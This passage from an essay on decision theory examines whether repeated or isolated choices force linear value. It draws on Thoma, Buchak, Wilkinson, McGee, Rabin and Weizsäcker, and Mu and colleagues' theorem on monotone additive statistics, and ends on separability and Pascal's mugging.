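Thoma reports $4,004.56 for the hundred bets, but the formula gives about $4,155. The agent refuses one or two bets but accepts any larger package. Buchak proved that as the number of bets increases, the REU per bet approaches the ordinary expected utility, which is the average gain when utility is linear.

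Thoma then points out that nobody faces just one bet. Every day, a commuter chooses between cycling, which always takes the same time, and a train that may be early or late. At lunch, the commuter chooses between a restaurant that is always bland and one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes unpleasant. If the stakes match Samuelson's, an agent with the squared risk function will cycle when planning two commutes at a time, but take the train when planning three. Planning two commutes together with the lunches changes the choice of both transport and restaurant, although lunch has no effect on whether the train is early or late.

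To decide which choices should be grouped together, Thoma relies on a common view in decision theory that a person should try to choose as they would if they could consider everything relevant to them. Every future gamble is relevant to this agent, so it should plan for all its choices at once. It will face a great many, mostly small and roughly independent, so it will act almost like an expected utility maximiser. She suggests that the colleague was probably already taking less favourable bets every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in shares.

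This is awkward for Buchak, whose theory was meant to show that ordinary caution can be rational. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, had already found a related difficulty with the Allais paradox. In that pair of choices, many people take a certain million over a gamble with a higher average payoff, but prefer the higher average when both options have a low chance of winning. Under one natural description of the gambles as part of a whole life, the agent in Buchak's standard model sought risk instead of avoiding it.

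Buchak's defenders could let each agent choose how far ahead to plan. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then fit both a person who takes every bet and a person who takes none. The function was supposed to describe a steady trait, how prudent or bold a person is, and it could no longer do so.

### Resolute, sophisticated and naive choice

An agent that plans to take a hundred bets may not carry out the plan. Suppose the agent with the squared risk function is offered one of Samuelson's bets on each of a hundred days and learns the results only at the end. Whether it accepts each bet depends on how it treats its own later choices.

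A resolute agent picks the best plan on the first day and keeps to it, so it takes all hundred bets. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and works backwards. It will refuse the last bet, because a single bet is worth −$25 to it. On day 99 it therefore faces what is in effect a single bet and refuses that too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. It takes no bets, though on the first day it would pay up to $4,155 for a way to commit itself to taking them all. A naive agent makes the best plan each day for the days that remain, without asking whether it will follow through. It takes 98 bets, then stops because the last two together are no longer attractive.

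The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that anyone who always carries out their plans, and who at each point considers only what can still happen, must satisfy independence. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up one of these two conditions. A resolute agent carries out its plans but lets past possibilities affect its present choices. On the hundredth day it takes a bet that it would refuse if the bet were offered alone, and several philosophers doubt that this is rational.

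Thoma defends resolute choice, but she also thinks the issue is less pressing in practice, because people rarely know which bet will be the last. If several more are always likely to follow, a sophisticated agent has no final bet to reason backward from and will accept the bets too.

### Where caution survives

Wilkinson agrees that repetition often leads cautious agents to choose as if they were maximising expected value, both under expected utility theory with a concave utility function and under Buchak's theory. But he finds exceptions under both theories, and some of them matter a great deal.

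A long run of choices does not always favour linear value. The simplest exception occurs when two options have the same average. A risk-averse agent prefers curing one person for certain to an even chance of curing two or none, and still prefers the sure cures when the choice is repeated a million times. Agents with constant absolute risk aversion are another exception, since the number of bets never changes whether they accept a bet.

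Wilkinson offers a proof that other expected utility maximisers eventually favour the option with higher expected value if their absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with the amount they have. This claim is too strong. Suppose an agent's utility for an amount v is −e^(−v) − e^(−2v). The agent's risk aversion falls steadily from nearly 2 towards 1 as v increases. But the agent refuses any number of bets with even chances of gaining 2 or losing 1, because each extra bet lowers both terms of the utility on average. Risk aversion has to fall far enough, so there are more exceptions than Wilkinson allows.

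Whether a lifetime contains enough repetitions depends on the agent's utility function. In the charity case, an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of cures prefers the sure cures for up to 2,540 repetitions. An agent whose utility is ln(v + 1) prefers the gamble only from 5,060 repetitions. Someone who gives every week for sixty years makes 3,120 donations, which is enough for the first agent to prefer the gamble but too few for the second.

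Buchak's agent with the squared risk function starts to prefer a gamble to a safe option at roughly (s/d)²/π repetitions, where s and d are again the gamble's standard deviation and average advantage. That is about 3 repetitions for Samuelson's bet and about 320,000 for the charity case, far more than the number Wilkinson gives. So Thoma's conclusion holds after very few repetitions for bets with a large advantage, but hardly applies to a long shot that is only 1% better than the safe option.

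Wilkinson considers high-stakes decisions the most important exception. He mentions Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision whether to fund research on the contraceptive pill. A lifetime of small gambles does little to dilute a risk of that size. For the agent with the squared risk function, a small gamble with standard deviation s, added to independent risks with a total standard deviation S, carries a penalty of about s²/(3.5S). Multiplying the stakes by ten multiplies the average gain by ten and the penalty by a hundred. So however many other risks the agent faces, it will refuse the gamble if the stakes are high enough.

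Thoma claimed only that the theories agree about small stakes, and thought this was enough to make Buchak's theory redundant. Wilkinson disagrees, because a moral theory that goes wrong only in the most serious decisions would still be a bad one.

Finally, sophisticated agents remain cautious near the end of a run of choices. An old philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune has no later gambles to average it with. Sophisticated agents can also remain cautious with many choices still ahead. Wilkinson replaces the sure cure with a 90% chance of a cure, so that even the safer choices build up some spread, and shows that a sophisticated agent will prefer the lobbying if enough choices lie ahead. But for the squared risk function, that takes about 750,000 choices, which is more donations than any person has left to make.

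### When each bet stakes everything

Repetition can also make linear value look much worse. In one thought experiment, a planet's inhabitants can take a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second planet just like it, far away, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. If they win, they can stake both planets on the next bet, and so on. Each planet has the same value, however many there are.

| Plays | Chance that anything survives | Planets if it does | Average number of planets |
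|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

Ten plays raise the expected value by 22% and leave about one chance in 840 that anyone is alive. A decider with linear value accepts every play, however many are offered, because each one raises the expected value by 2%. A decider whose value is the square root of the number of planets refuses the first play, because 0.51 × √2 is about 0.72, which is less than the value of 1 from refusing.

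The law of large numbers doesn't help the linear decider here, because one loss ends the series and later wins can't make up for it. The linear decider can still answer that a 0.12% chance of 1,024 planets is better than one planet for certain. But that is simply the claim that value is linear and that one should maximise its average, and a prediction about what will almost certainly happen no longer supports it.

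If the inhabitants could choose how much to stake, a different rule would do best in the typical case. *On The Independence Axiom* draws on the work of Ole Peters, who recommends maximising the long-run rate of growth. This amounts to using a linear utility function when gains and losses add up, as with Samuelson's bet, and a logarithmic one when they multiply the amount already there. A long run therefore favours linear choices in the first setting and concave choices in the second. At even odds and a 51% chance of winning, the logarithmic rule is to stake 2% of the total on each toss. After 10,000 tosses the typical result is about 7.4 times the starting amount, while someone who staked everything each time would have been ruined long before.

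If 10,000 separate planets each take the original bet once, with independent tosses, the average total is 10,200 planets, with a standard deviation of 100. The chance that the total rises is about 98%. With a million planets, the total would drop only if the result were more than 20 standard deviations below average. The square-root decider agrees with the linear one that all the planets should play. For 10,000 planets, the square-root value starts at 100 and rises to about 100.99 on average. The same decider would refuse the bet if there were only one planet.

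Starting with many planets only delays the likely loss of everything if each planet keeps staking all it has on a single toss. Suppose each of the 10,000 planets keeps playing, and one toss per round decides the fate of all the copies it has won so far. After 20 rounds the average total has risen by 49%, but the chance that anything survives is 1.4%. If every copy tosses its own coin instead, the odds and the average stay the same, but the descendants of a single planet have a 4% chance of never dying out, and those of 10,000 planets are practically certain to survive and multiply.

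### McGee's infinite series of bets

Vann McGee devised a series of bets against anyone for whom value has no upper limit. Each bet is favourable, but together they guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents the bets in dollars, for someone who values every dollar equally. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the payoffs depend on when that happens.

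| | Average gain | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | $1.50 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | $0.25 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | $0.125 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | $0.0625 | | | −$22 | +$45 |
| Bet 5 | $0.03125 | | | | −$46 |
| All bets | | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

The pattern continues for ever. On whichever toss tails first appears, the gain on one bet is a dollar less than the loss on the next. (If tails never appears, which has probability zero, the first bet loses a dollar.) A person who accepts every favourable bet therefore loses $1 however the coin lands. The average gains of the separate bets add up to $2, but the average result of taking them all is −$1. This can happen only because the prizes grow without limit. If total value had an upper limit, the later prizes could not be worth enough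 to make their bets favourable. The essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses McGee's argument to support bounded utility for this reason.

The obvious reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets, and no finite part of the series guarantees a loss. Someone who takes only the first ten bets loses $1 with a probability of 99.8%, but has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, and gains about $2 on average. McGee concedes that the series has no practical importance, but he would find it surprising if only beings with finitely many decisions to make could choose rationally. In practice, the ten bets raise only the same worry as the devil's tickets, about accepting an almost certain loss for a very unlikely prize.

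Other replies accept the infinite case but deny that it counts against unbounded value. One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − ..., whose terms can be paired to give either endless +1s or endless −1s. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there must be a largest number. Another reader suggests that value may be unbounded as long as huge amounts of it are improbable enough, because a bookmaker could not then credibly offer the later prizes. The essay's author thinks this requires an oddly strong prior conviction that the world is small.

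Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case that involves no chance. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Each evening, as the man is about to leave Hell, God makes the offer again, and the promised days in Heaven accumulate. Each deal is good on its own, but if he accepts every one, he spends eternity in Hell. Any finite number of deals would have left him better off.

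A limit on value does not remove puzzles of this type. Suppose a prize is worth 1 − 1/n if you collect it on day n. Its value never reaches 1, but waiting another day always improves it, and waiting for ever gets you nothing. So it would be strange to treat McGee's series as decisive against unbounded value when similar series also lead people with bounded value to a bad outcome.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that sure losses of this kind are no evidence of irrationality in infinite cases. They argue that each choice was right when the agent made it, and that the agent lacked a way to bind itself to stop. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which excuses a decision rule for any disaster that befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that it has surprising consequences in other debates about rational choice. Separate instances on distant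 planets cannot bind each other, though a single agent may find some way to bind itself.

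## What happens when separate deciders cannot coordinate?

Deciders who cannot consult each other don't need an infinite series of bets to reach a result that none of them wants. Two ordinary choices are enough. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published in 1981. Volunteers in London received two decisions on one sheet of paper and learned that the gains and losses from both would add up:

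- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing

A and D are each understandable on their own. A pays only ten pence less than B on average and carries no risk, while D at least offers a chance of losing nothing. Adding the amounts makes the pair look much worse.

| Choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
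|---|---|---|
| A with D | £2.40 − £0 = +£2.40 | £2.40 − £10 = −£7.60 |
| B with C | £10 − £7.50 = +£2.50 | £0 − £7.50 = −£7.50 |

B with C pays ten pence more than A with D in both columns, so it *stochastically dominates* A with D, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level.

The hundred instances' combined result of −200 was bad only when judged by their own value function, but nobody who wants more money can prefer A with D, whatever the shape of their value function. An argument based on dominance therefore doesn't need premise 3, that the same function ranks a single trade and the total of all the trades. It needs only the assumption that more money is better.

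### How people group their choices

In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 60% of participants chose A and D for small real stakes, and 73% for large imaginary ones. Rabin and Weizsäcker found the pattern less often among 53 volunteers playing for real money, with 28% choosing A and D and 11% choosing B and C. The share choosing A and D was 34% when the same amounts were imaginary and 54% when the imaginary amounts were a hundred times larger. In their survey of American households, 66% chose A and D.

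Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave some participants a single choice among the four combined gambles, with the amounts already added up. Nobody in the laboratory chose A with D, and only 6% did in the survey. Most people seem to avoid the bad combination when someone else does the addition, so the cause is probably narrow bracketing rather than an unusual taste. But for another pair of choices in the survey, 29% of respondents chose a dominated combination even with the amounts added up, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for that.

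Their statistical model attributes about 89% of the survey choices to narrow bracketing, assuming that everyone has the same preferences and brackets either completely narrowly or completely broadly. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, point out another limit of the earlier experiments: no answer could have proved that a person was not bracketing narrowly. Choosing A and D proves that someone did not combine the decisions, but the other answers reveal little about how people reached them.

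Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments in which participants built investment portfolios, allocated money between people, or shopped for fictitious goods with assigned payoffs. The same budget appeared in several decisions. Someone who considers each budget separately (narrow bracketing) should choose consistently from it wherever it appears, while someone who considers the whole decision (broad bracketing) should adjust to the other budgets. Depending on the experiment, the choices of 40–43% of participants fitted only narrow bracketing, and those of 0–15% fitted only broad bracketing. Most of the others fitted neither. When they assigned each person to the model that best predicted their choices, allowing for how much behaviour each model permits, 73% were narrow bracketers, 14% were broad bracketers and 5% were in between.

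These participants could have added up their choices because they had all the necessary information. An isolated instance cannot, so the useful question is which preferences would let instances decide separately without ending up with a dominated total.

### Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that any narrow bracketer without constant absolute risk aversion will pick a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices, each between two options. The proof assumes that the decider can compare all gambles, always prefers more to less, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. It does not assume expected utility theory.

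The construction also works for lives. Suppose two instances are on different planets, and each applies the square-root value function only to the lives it saves.

1. One instance can save 5 lives for certain or take an even chance of saving 16 or none. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 4 lives, so this instance takes the sure 5.
2. The other can save 15 lives for certain or take an even chance of saving 25 or 9. The certainty equivalent is 16 lives, so this instance gambles.
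3. Together they save either 14 or 30 lives, with equal probability. If each had chosen its other option, they would have saved either 15 or 31.

The gamble between 9 and 25 lives is the gamble between 0 and 16 with nine lives added to each outcome. The square-root decider gives up three lives on average to avoid the lower gamble, but will not give up two to avoid the higher one. Taking the lower gamble and avoiding the higher one instead would leave the same amount of risk and save one more life on average.

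A pair of this kind exists whenever adding a fixed amount to all of a gamble's outcomes changes how much someone will sacrifice to avoid it. Among deciders who maximise expected utility, the sacrifice stays constant only for those with exponential or linear utility. It changes for those with logarithmic utility or the bounded utility function 100n/(n + 9).

The theorem requires only that the instances share a preference and apply it separately. They don't have to choose alike, since they face different problems, and one plays safe while the other gambles. The argument can therefore drop premise 1 as well, and opponents can no longer answer it by denying that like-minded deciders act in the same way. The argument now depends almost entirely on premise 2, that each instance should decide as it would if it were the only one.

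Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate from their survey-based estimates of people's preferences that a typical person could lose about $183 on a single pair of choices with outcomes ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500. For most commonly used utility functions, the possible loss grows without limit as the range of outcomes widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not try to measure how often people face such pairs of choices in ordinary life.

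Someone who cares mostly about the total still has this problem. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a person who maximises a weighted average of the expected utility of the total and the expected utilities of the separate results. Unless the utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, this person will choose a dominated combination in some pair of problems, however small the weight on the separate results. An instance that wanted the whole world to go well, but gave slight extra weight to its own contribution, would have the same problem.

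### The complete condition

Constant risk aversion of this kind is not always enough outside expected utility theory. For the agent from the last section, who has linear utility and the squared risk function, adding a fixed sum to a gamble raises its value by exactly that sum, so Rabin and Weizsäcker's construction does not work against this agent. But the agent values one of Samuelson's bets at −$25 and two of them together at −$12.50.

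Suppose there are three such agents. One must either take a package of two bets or pay $13, and it takes the package. The other two must each either take a single bet or pay $24, and they both pay. The total is the result of two bets minus $48. If all three had chosen differently, the total would have been the result of two bets minus $13, which is $35 better for any given result of the bets.

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for avoiding all such losses. In its example, a bank's trader chooses between two contracts for hog futures, and an administrator chooses between two insurance policies for the building. The risks are independent and the employees don't consult each other. If the condition holds, the bank can be sure that no other pair of choices would have dominated the pair they make.

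The answer is that both employees must have the same preferences, and that a *monotone additive statistic* must represent those preferences. A statistic here is a rule that assigns a number to every gamble with bounded outcomes. The number depends only on the possible amounts and their probabilities, and a sure amount receives itself as its number. The statistic also needs two further properties:

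- It is *monotone* if a gamble that stochastically dominates another never receives a lower number.
- It is *additive* if the number for the sum of two independent gambles is always the sum of their separate numbers.

The average is both monotone and additive. The median is monotone but not additive. For example, a 40% chance of winning £1 has a median of zero, but two independent chances like this have a combined median of £1, because the probability of winning at least once is 64%. Variance is additive for independent gambles but not monotone, because a better gamble can have a lower variance than a worse one.

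When a monotone additive statistic represents a preference, the statistic is the certainty equivalent. If two deciders each choose the option with the higher certainty equivalent, the sum of their chosen options also has a higher certainty equivalent than the sum of the options they rejected. The rejected sum therefore cannot dominate the chosen one.

The condition is also necessary. Mu and colleagues prove this for two deciders under two mild assumptions, that deciders always prefer more money and that a sufficiently small change in the amounts never reverses a strict preference. The agents who lost $35 illustrate the argument for three deciders. If a package of two independent gambles has a higher certainty equivalent than the two gambles have separately, one decider will keep the package when offered slightly less than it is worth to them. Two others will each exchange one of the separate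 gambles for slightly more than it is worth to them. Reversing all three choices would leave the group with the same risk and a larger sure payment. If the package has the lower certainty equivalent, the same argument works with the opposite choices.

The deciders must also have identical preferences. Suppose two deciders each have an independent copy of a gamble, which is worth £40 to the first and £50 to the second. If someone offers the first £41 for its copy and the second £49, only the first will sell, and together they end up with one gamble and £41. If only the second had sold, they would have had one gamble and £49. Instances meet this part of the condition automatically, because they have the same preferences by definition.

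### What the safe preferences look like

For a decider with constant absolute risk aversion a, the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

C(a, X) = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)],

where E stands for the average. When X and Y are independent, the average of e^(−a(X+Y)) is the product of the averages for X and Y. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the certainty equivalents add. As a approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. A very large a gives nearly the worst possible outcome, and a very large negative a, which describes a decider who likes risk, gives nearly the best.

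Mu and colleagues proved that every monotone additive statistic is a weighted average of these certainty equivalents:

Φ(X) = w₁C(a₁, X) + w₂C(a₂, X) + …

The weights are positive and sum to one. In the general case, they may be spread over a continuous range of values of a, including zero and plus and minus infinity.

It is easy to check that such averages are monotone and additive, but much harder to prove that nothing else is. The proof uses the fact that adding the same independent risk to two gambles can make one dominate the other when neither did before. In one of the paper's examples, with the amounts multiplied by five, gamble X has a one-third chance of winning £5 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble Y is equally likely to produce any result from a loss of £3 to a gain of £2. Neither dominates the other, because X never loses money but Y is more likely to make a profit (40% against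 33%). If an independent coin toss then adds £1 to each gamble's result or subtracts £1 from it, X dominates Y.

Any monotone additive statistic must therefore rank X at least as high as Y, because the coin toss adds the same amount to both. Mu and colleagues show that a suitable extra risk exists whenever X has a higher certainty equivalent than Y at every level of constant risk aversion, from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking. So a monotone additive statistic can't rank Y above X when all those certainty equivalents rank X higher, and a standard theorem of analysis then implies that the statistic is a weighted average of them.

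The result permits a surprising range of attitudes. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the certainty equivalents for a = 0.05 and a = −0.05 per dollar. They value a 1% chance of winning $100 at about $9.16, so they will buy a lottery ticket offering that chance for $1. They will also pay up to $9.16 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. A population of such people could buy both lottery tickets and insurance without coordinating, and no other set of choices would have dominated theirs. However, they do not maximise expected utility, which requires putting all the weight on a single value of a.

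### A bounded value function that passes

Mu and colleagues wrote about organisations and risk, but their theorem is also the most rigorous form of the repeated-decision argument. It applies to every preference that meets a few mild conditions, and it rules out only preferences that lead to results nobody who prefers more to less could welcome. Linear value passes this test, but so do some preferences that are far from linear, including one with an upper limit on value.

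Let the value of saving n lives be 100(1 − e^(−n/10)). The first life adds about 9.5, and the total value stays below 100 no matter how many lives are saved. Suppose an instance with this value function can take a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving 10 lives and otherwise saves none.

| Independent gambles | Average lives saved | Certainty equivalent | Per gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
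| 2 | 10 | 7.60 | 3.80 |
| 100 | 500 | 379.9 | 3.80 |

If each of a hundred isolated instances can instead save 4 lives for certain, they all refuse the gamble, and their common value function also ranks saving 400 lives for certain above the hundred gambles. If the safe option saves only 3 lives, they all gamble, and the function also ranks the hundred gambles above saving 300 for certain.

The same decider also avoids the mistake that led the square-root deciders to save one fewer life. It values the even chance of 16 lives or none at 5.09 lives, so it takes that gamble over the sure 5. It values the even chance of 25 or 9 at 14.09, so it takes the sure 15 over that gamble. Together, the two choices save either 15 or 31 lives.

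A defender of bounded value can therefore accept the whole dominance argument by adopting an exponential function, but the resulting choices are hard to defend. A hundred independent gambles have about a 97% chance of saving more than 400 lives, yet the exponential decider prefers saving 400 for certain. The same decider would refuse a gamble with equal chances of losing seven lives and saving any number, however large, which is the kind of extreme caution Rabin's calibration theorem describes. Changing the 10 in the exponent changes these thresholds but does not remove them.

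Someone who keeps the square root could instead reply that the theorem identifies preferences that separate deciders can safely apply without considering each other, but doesn't show that every other preference is unsound. Mu and colleagues ask how much coordination an organisation needs. A bank whose employees fail the test could let them talk to each other, and nobody would conclude that the bank values money incorrectly. Instances on distant planets cannot talk, so on this view their isolation is to blame for an occasional lost life. The reply has some force. It denies the dominance argument's assumption that a sound preference must work equally well for deciders who know nothing of each other.

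### What would force linearity

The exponential function passes only because the gambles are independent. Suppose a single coin toss settles the gambles on two planets. One instance can save 4 lives for certain, or 10 if the coin lands heads. The other can save 4 for certain, or 10 if it lands tails. Using the exponential function, each instance values its gamble at 3.80 lives and takes the sure 4, so together they save 8. If both had gambled, they would have saved 10 however the coin landed.

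Rabin and Weizsäcker use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to show that any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral will choose a dominated total in some series of correlated gambles. Mu and colleagues similarly point out that the average is the only statistic that adds for every pair of gambles, however they are related. When the number of possible states of the world is finite, it is also the only monotone statistic that adds for all pairs with zero correlation, which is a weaker condition than independence.

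Linearity therefore follows from a stronger premise, that a sound preference must keep isolated deciders from reaching dominated totals even when their gambles are connected in ways they don't know about. This is a demanding requirement. An instance that knew about the coin would have an excellent reason to gamble, and the exponential decider goes wrong only because it doesn't know about the coin. A linear decider makes the right choice without that information, which is convenient but doesn't prove that lives have linear value.

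Shared risks also bring back the original conflict between one decision and many. Suppose one coin toss settles the same gamble for a hundred instances, so that each saves 10 lives on heads and none on tails. An exponential decider prefers this gamble to saving 3 lives for certain. But if they all gamble, they save either 1,000 lives or none, which has an expected value of 50, while saving 300 lives for certain would have been worth almost 100. Neither option dominates the other, and a linear decider would prefer the gamble, but the exponential deciders have roughly halved the expected value by their own standard. Gambles often share a risk, for example when they depend on whether the same drug works.

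Another argument for linearity depends on very large possible losses. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier proof by three of them that the average is the only monotone additive statistic if the gambles may have fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. For some of these gambles, the exponential decider's expected disutility is infinite, so no finite sum is equivalent to them. But a cautious exponential decider has this problem only with losses. If the worst result is that nobody is saved, every gamble has a certainty equivalent, however fat its upper tail, and the argument does not rule out the exponential function.

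Instances that decide separately can get a worse result than they would by coordinating, even when every outcome is certain. Suppose they also care about some other good, each unit of which is worth 1. With the bounded function above, the first life saved is worth about 9.5 and the eleventh about 3.5. An instance that can save one life or none will therefore give up 9 units to save it. Another, which can save ten lives without giving up anything or eleven by giving up 4 units, will save only ten. Together they save 11 lives and give up 9 units. If each had made the other choice, they would have saved 11 lives and given up 4 units.

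Isolated deciders can avoid losses of this kind only if they trade the two goods at the same rate whatever amounts they have. If the other good has linear value, lives must then have linear value too. This result is stronger than the one for sure trades in the first section, where every instance made the same trade and the conflict disappeared if the good given up also had diminishing value. When instances face different trades, they can end up with a dominated total even if both goods have diminishing value.

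A constant rate of exchange does not determine a decider's attitude to risk. A decider could add lives and the other good at a fixed rate, apply an exponential utility function to the sum, and still pass the tests for sure trades and for independent gambles. Only the premise about connected gambles, or the one about fat-tailed losses, would require the decider to be risk-neutral.

### Coordination within groups

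Many cases fall between complete isolation and complete coordination. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, provide a general framework for them. In one application, a person with several sources of income sorts the sources into brackets, evaluates the risks within each bracket together, and then combines the results across brackets. Bracketing is narrow when each source has its own bracket and broad when all the sources share one.

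Ke and Zhang show that coarser bracketing makes it easier to satisfy stochastic dominance. They also find that finer bracketing can strengthen a preference for receiving the same overall risk from one source instead of several. For example, in the case of two planets with one coin, someone who values each gamble separately with the exponential function puts them at 3.80 lives each, or 7.60 in total. Someone who evaluates them together sees that the total is certain to be 10 lives.

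Evaluating the gambles together helps here only if the decider knows they are linked. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) distinguishes narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, in which a person combines all the risks but treats them as independent. An exponential decider who adds up the two gambles but assumes they depend on separate coins still values them at 7.60 lives and so takes the sure 8. For the square-root deciders who lost a life, the gambles really were independent, so evaluating them together would have been enough.

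The same distinction applies to groups of instances. If the instances on each planet can consult each other but the planets cannot communicate, each planet is effectively a single decider. Grouping removes the losses within each planet, but Mu and colleagues' condition still applies between planets. If each of two planets applies the square root to only the lives it saves, they can still save 14 or 30 lives when 15 or 31 were possible.

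## Should a choice depend on what exists far away?

Those planets lose a life because the people on each planet decide as if the other did not exist. A defender of non-linear value can reply that each group should take the other planet into account, but many people find this hard to believe. The planets cannot affect each other, so it seems odd that someone on the first should need to know anything about the second before deciding whom to help.

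*Separability* turns this reaction into the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on a background that is the same under both. The closely related Linear Utility Hypothesis holds that the state of the rest of the universe never changes how much value someone's experiences add, so n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis already accepts linear value, so a repeated-decision argument is useful only if it can persuade people who don't accept the hypothesis.

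### The local gods argument

*Biting the bullet on Pascal's mugging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to do this. It concerns a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving a quadrillion and one lives. The gamble saves very slightly more than one life on average, but most people would take the sure life. The post argues that they should gamble:

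1. A god rules W identical planets that cannot affect each other, and decides how many of them will gamble. The gambles are independent, and every other planet saves one life for certain. If W is large enough, gambling everywhere is almost sure to save more lives than gambling nowhere, so it is the better plan.
2. Suppose the god moves from the worse plan to the better one by adding one gambling planet at a time. At least one of these steps must be an improvement. Call it the step from k gambling planets to k + 1.
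3. Now replace the god with W local gods, one for each planet. One of them knows that exactly k of the others will gamble. Its choice decides whether k or k + 1 planets gamble, so it should gamble.
4. It would be absurd if the right choice depended on planets that have no connection with the decider's own. So anyone offered the gamble should take it, whether or not other planets exist.

For the post's own gamble, "large enough" means a W of about 4 × 10^45 planets, the point at which the average lead from gambling everywhere reaches two standard deviations.

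### Checking the steps

The steps are easier to check with a smaller gamble. On each planet, the choice is between saving one life for certain and taking an even chance of saving three lives or none. Compared with saving the one life, the gamble gains two lives or loses one, so it is Samuelson's bet with a life in place of each $100.

Not everyone has to accept the first step. The exponential decider from the last section refuses some favourable gambles however many planets take part, and Samuelson's objection to relying on a high chance of coming out ahead also applies. But few people would want to defend the exponential decider's choice, and a square-root decider agrees with the post that all the planets should gamble if there are enough of them.

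The second step holds for anyone who can give each plan a number. If no change from one plan to the next raised the number, the last plan could not have a higher number than the first. But this doesn't show which change is the improvement. The table shows how an agent who follows Buchak's theory, with linear utility and the squared risk function, values the god's plans, in lives, compared with no planet gambling.

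| Planets that gamble | Value compared with none | Change from the last planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 3 | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| 4 | +0.36 | +0.27 |

The plan gets worse if one planet gambles, but improves if a second gambles too. A local god with these preferences should therefore gamble if it knows that one other god is gambling and refuse if it knows that none is, and both choices follow from the same consistent ranking of plans.

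The square-root value function raises a different difficulty. Suppose there are two planets. If neither gambles, the square root of the total number of lives is 1.41. If one gambles, the average square root is 1.50, and if both do, it is 1.48. So the first gamble is an improvement and the second is not. Yet a square-root decider who is alone in the universe should refuse the gamble, since it scores 0.87 on average and the sure life scores 1. The first gamble on two planets is a different choice because a life is already safe on the other planet. For the post's original gamble, the square-root decider would need about 2.5 × 10^29 other lives to be safe before gambling became the better choice.

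The third step is sound for a local god who cares about the total, so the argument depends on the fourth step, separability. If the ranking of the gamble against the sure life doesn't depend on what happens on other planets, then either every switch to the gamble is an improvement or none is, and the good result for W planets carries over to one. This is Samuelson's induction in reverse, since the post argues from accepting many gambles to accepting one. Both conclusions follow only if the answer stays the same as the background changes.

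The post's defence of the fourth step is that the other planets can't affect anything the decider can affect. But this shows only that the planets are causally isolated. Suppose a species of bird lives on two islands, and neither population has any influence on the other. Many people would still think it much worse to lose the birds on one island if those on the other had already died out. They may be wrong, but they can hold this view while accepting that the two populations are causally isolated.

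### Ancient Egypt

A better-known case for separability comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Jeff McMahan published it in 1981, though people often credit it to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It began as an objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing.

Suppose the people now alive have an average wellbeing of 60, and a couple could have a child whose wellbeing would be 70. The child would raise the average. But if an equal number of ancient Egyptians had an average of 90, the average over everyone is 75, and the same child would lower it. Whether the couple should have the child then depends on research into ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

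Non-linear value has a similar implication. The square-root decider from the first section would give up something worth 3 to save the only life but not to save the hundredth, and should still refuse to save the hundredth if the other 99 people lived and died thousands of years ago. The total includes many billions of past lives, so a few more or fewer ancient Egyptians would hardly change the value of saving one more life, but the objection is that they should not change it at all.

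Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, extends the objection to gambles. He defends what he calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two gambles never changes their ranking. He also worries that a theory that makes our choices depend on the past gives us little guidance, because we know very little about most of it.

Wilkinson says that expected utility theory violates the principle if its utility function is concave or bounded. The theory does violate it with the square root and with the bounded function 100n/(n + 9), but not with the exponential function, because that function has constant absolute risk aversion.

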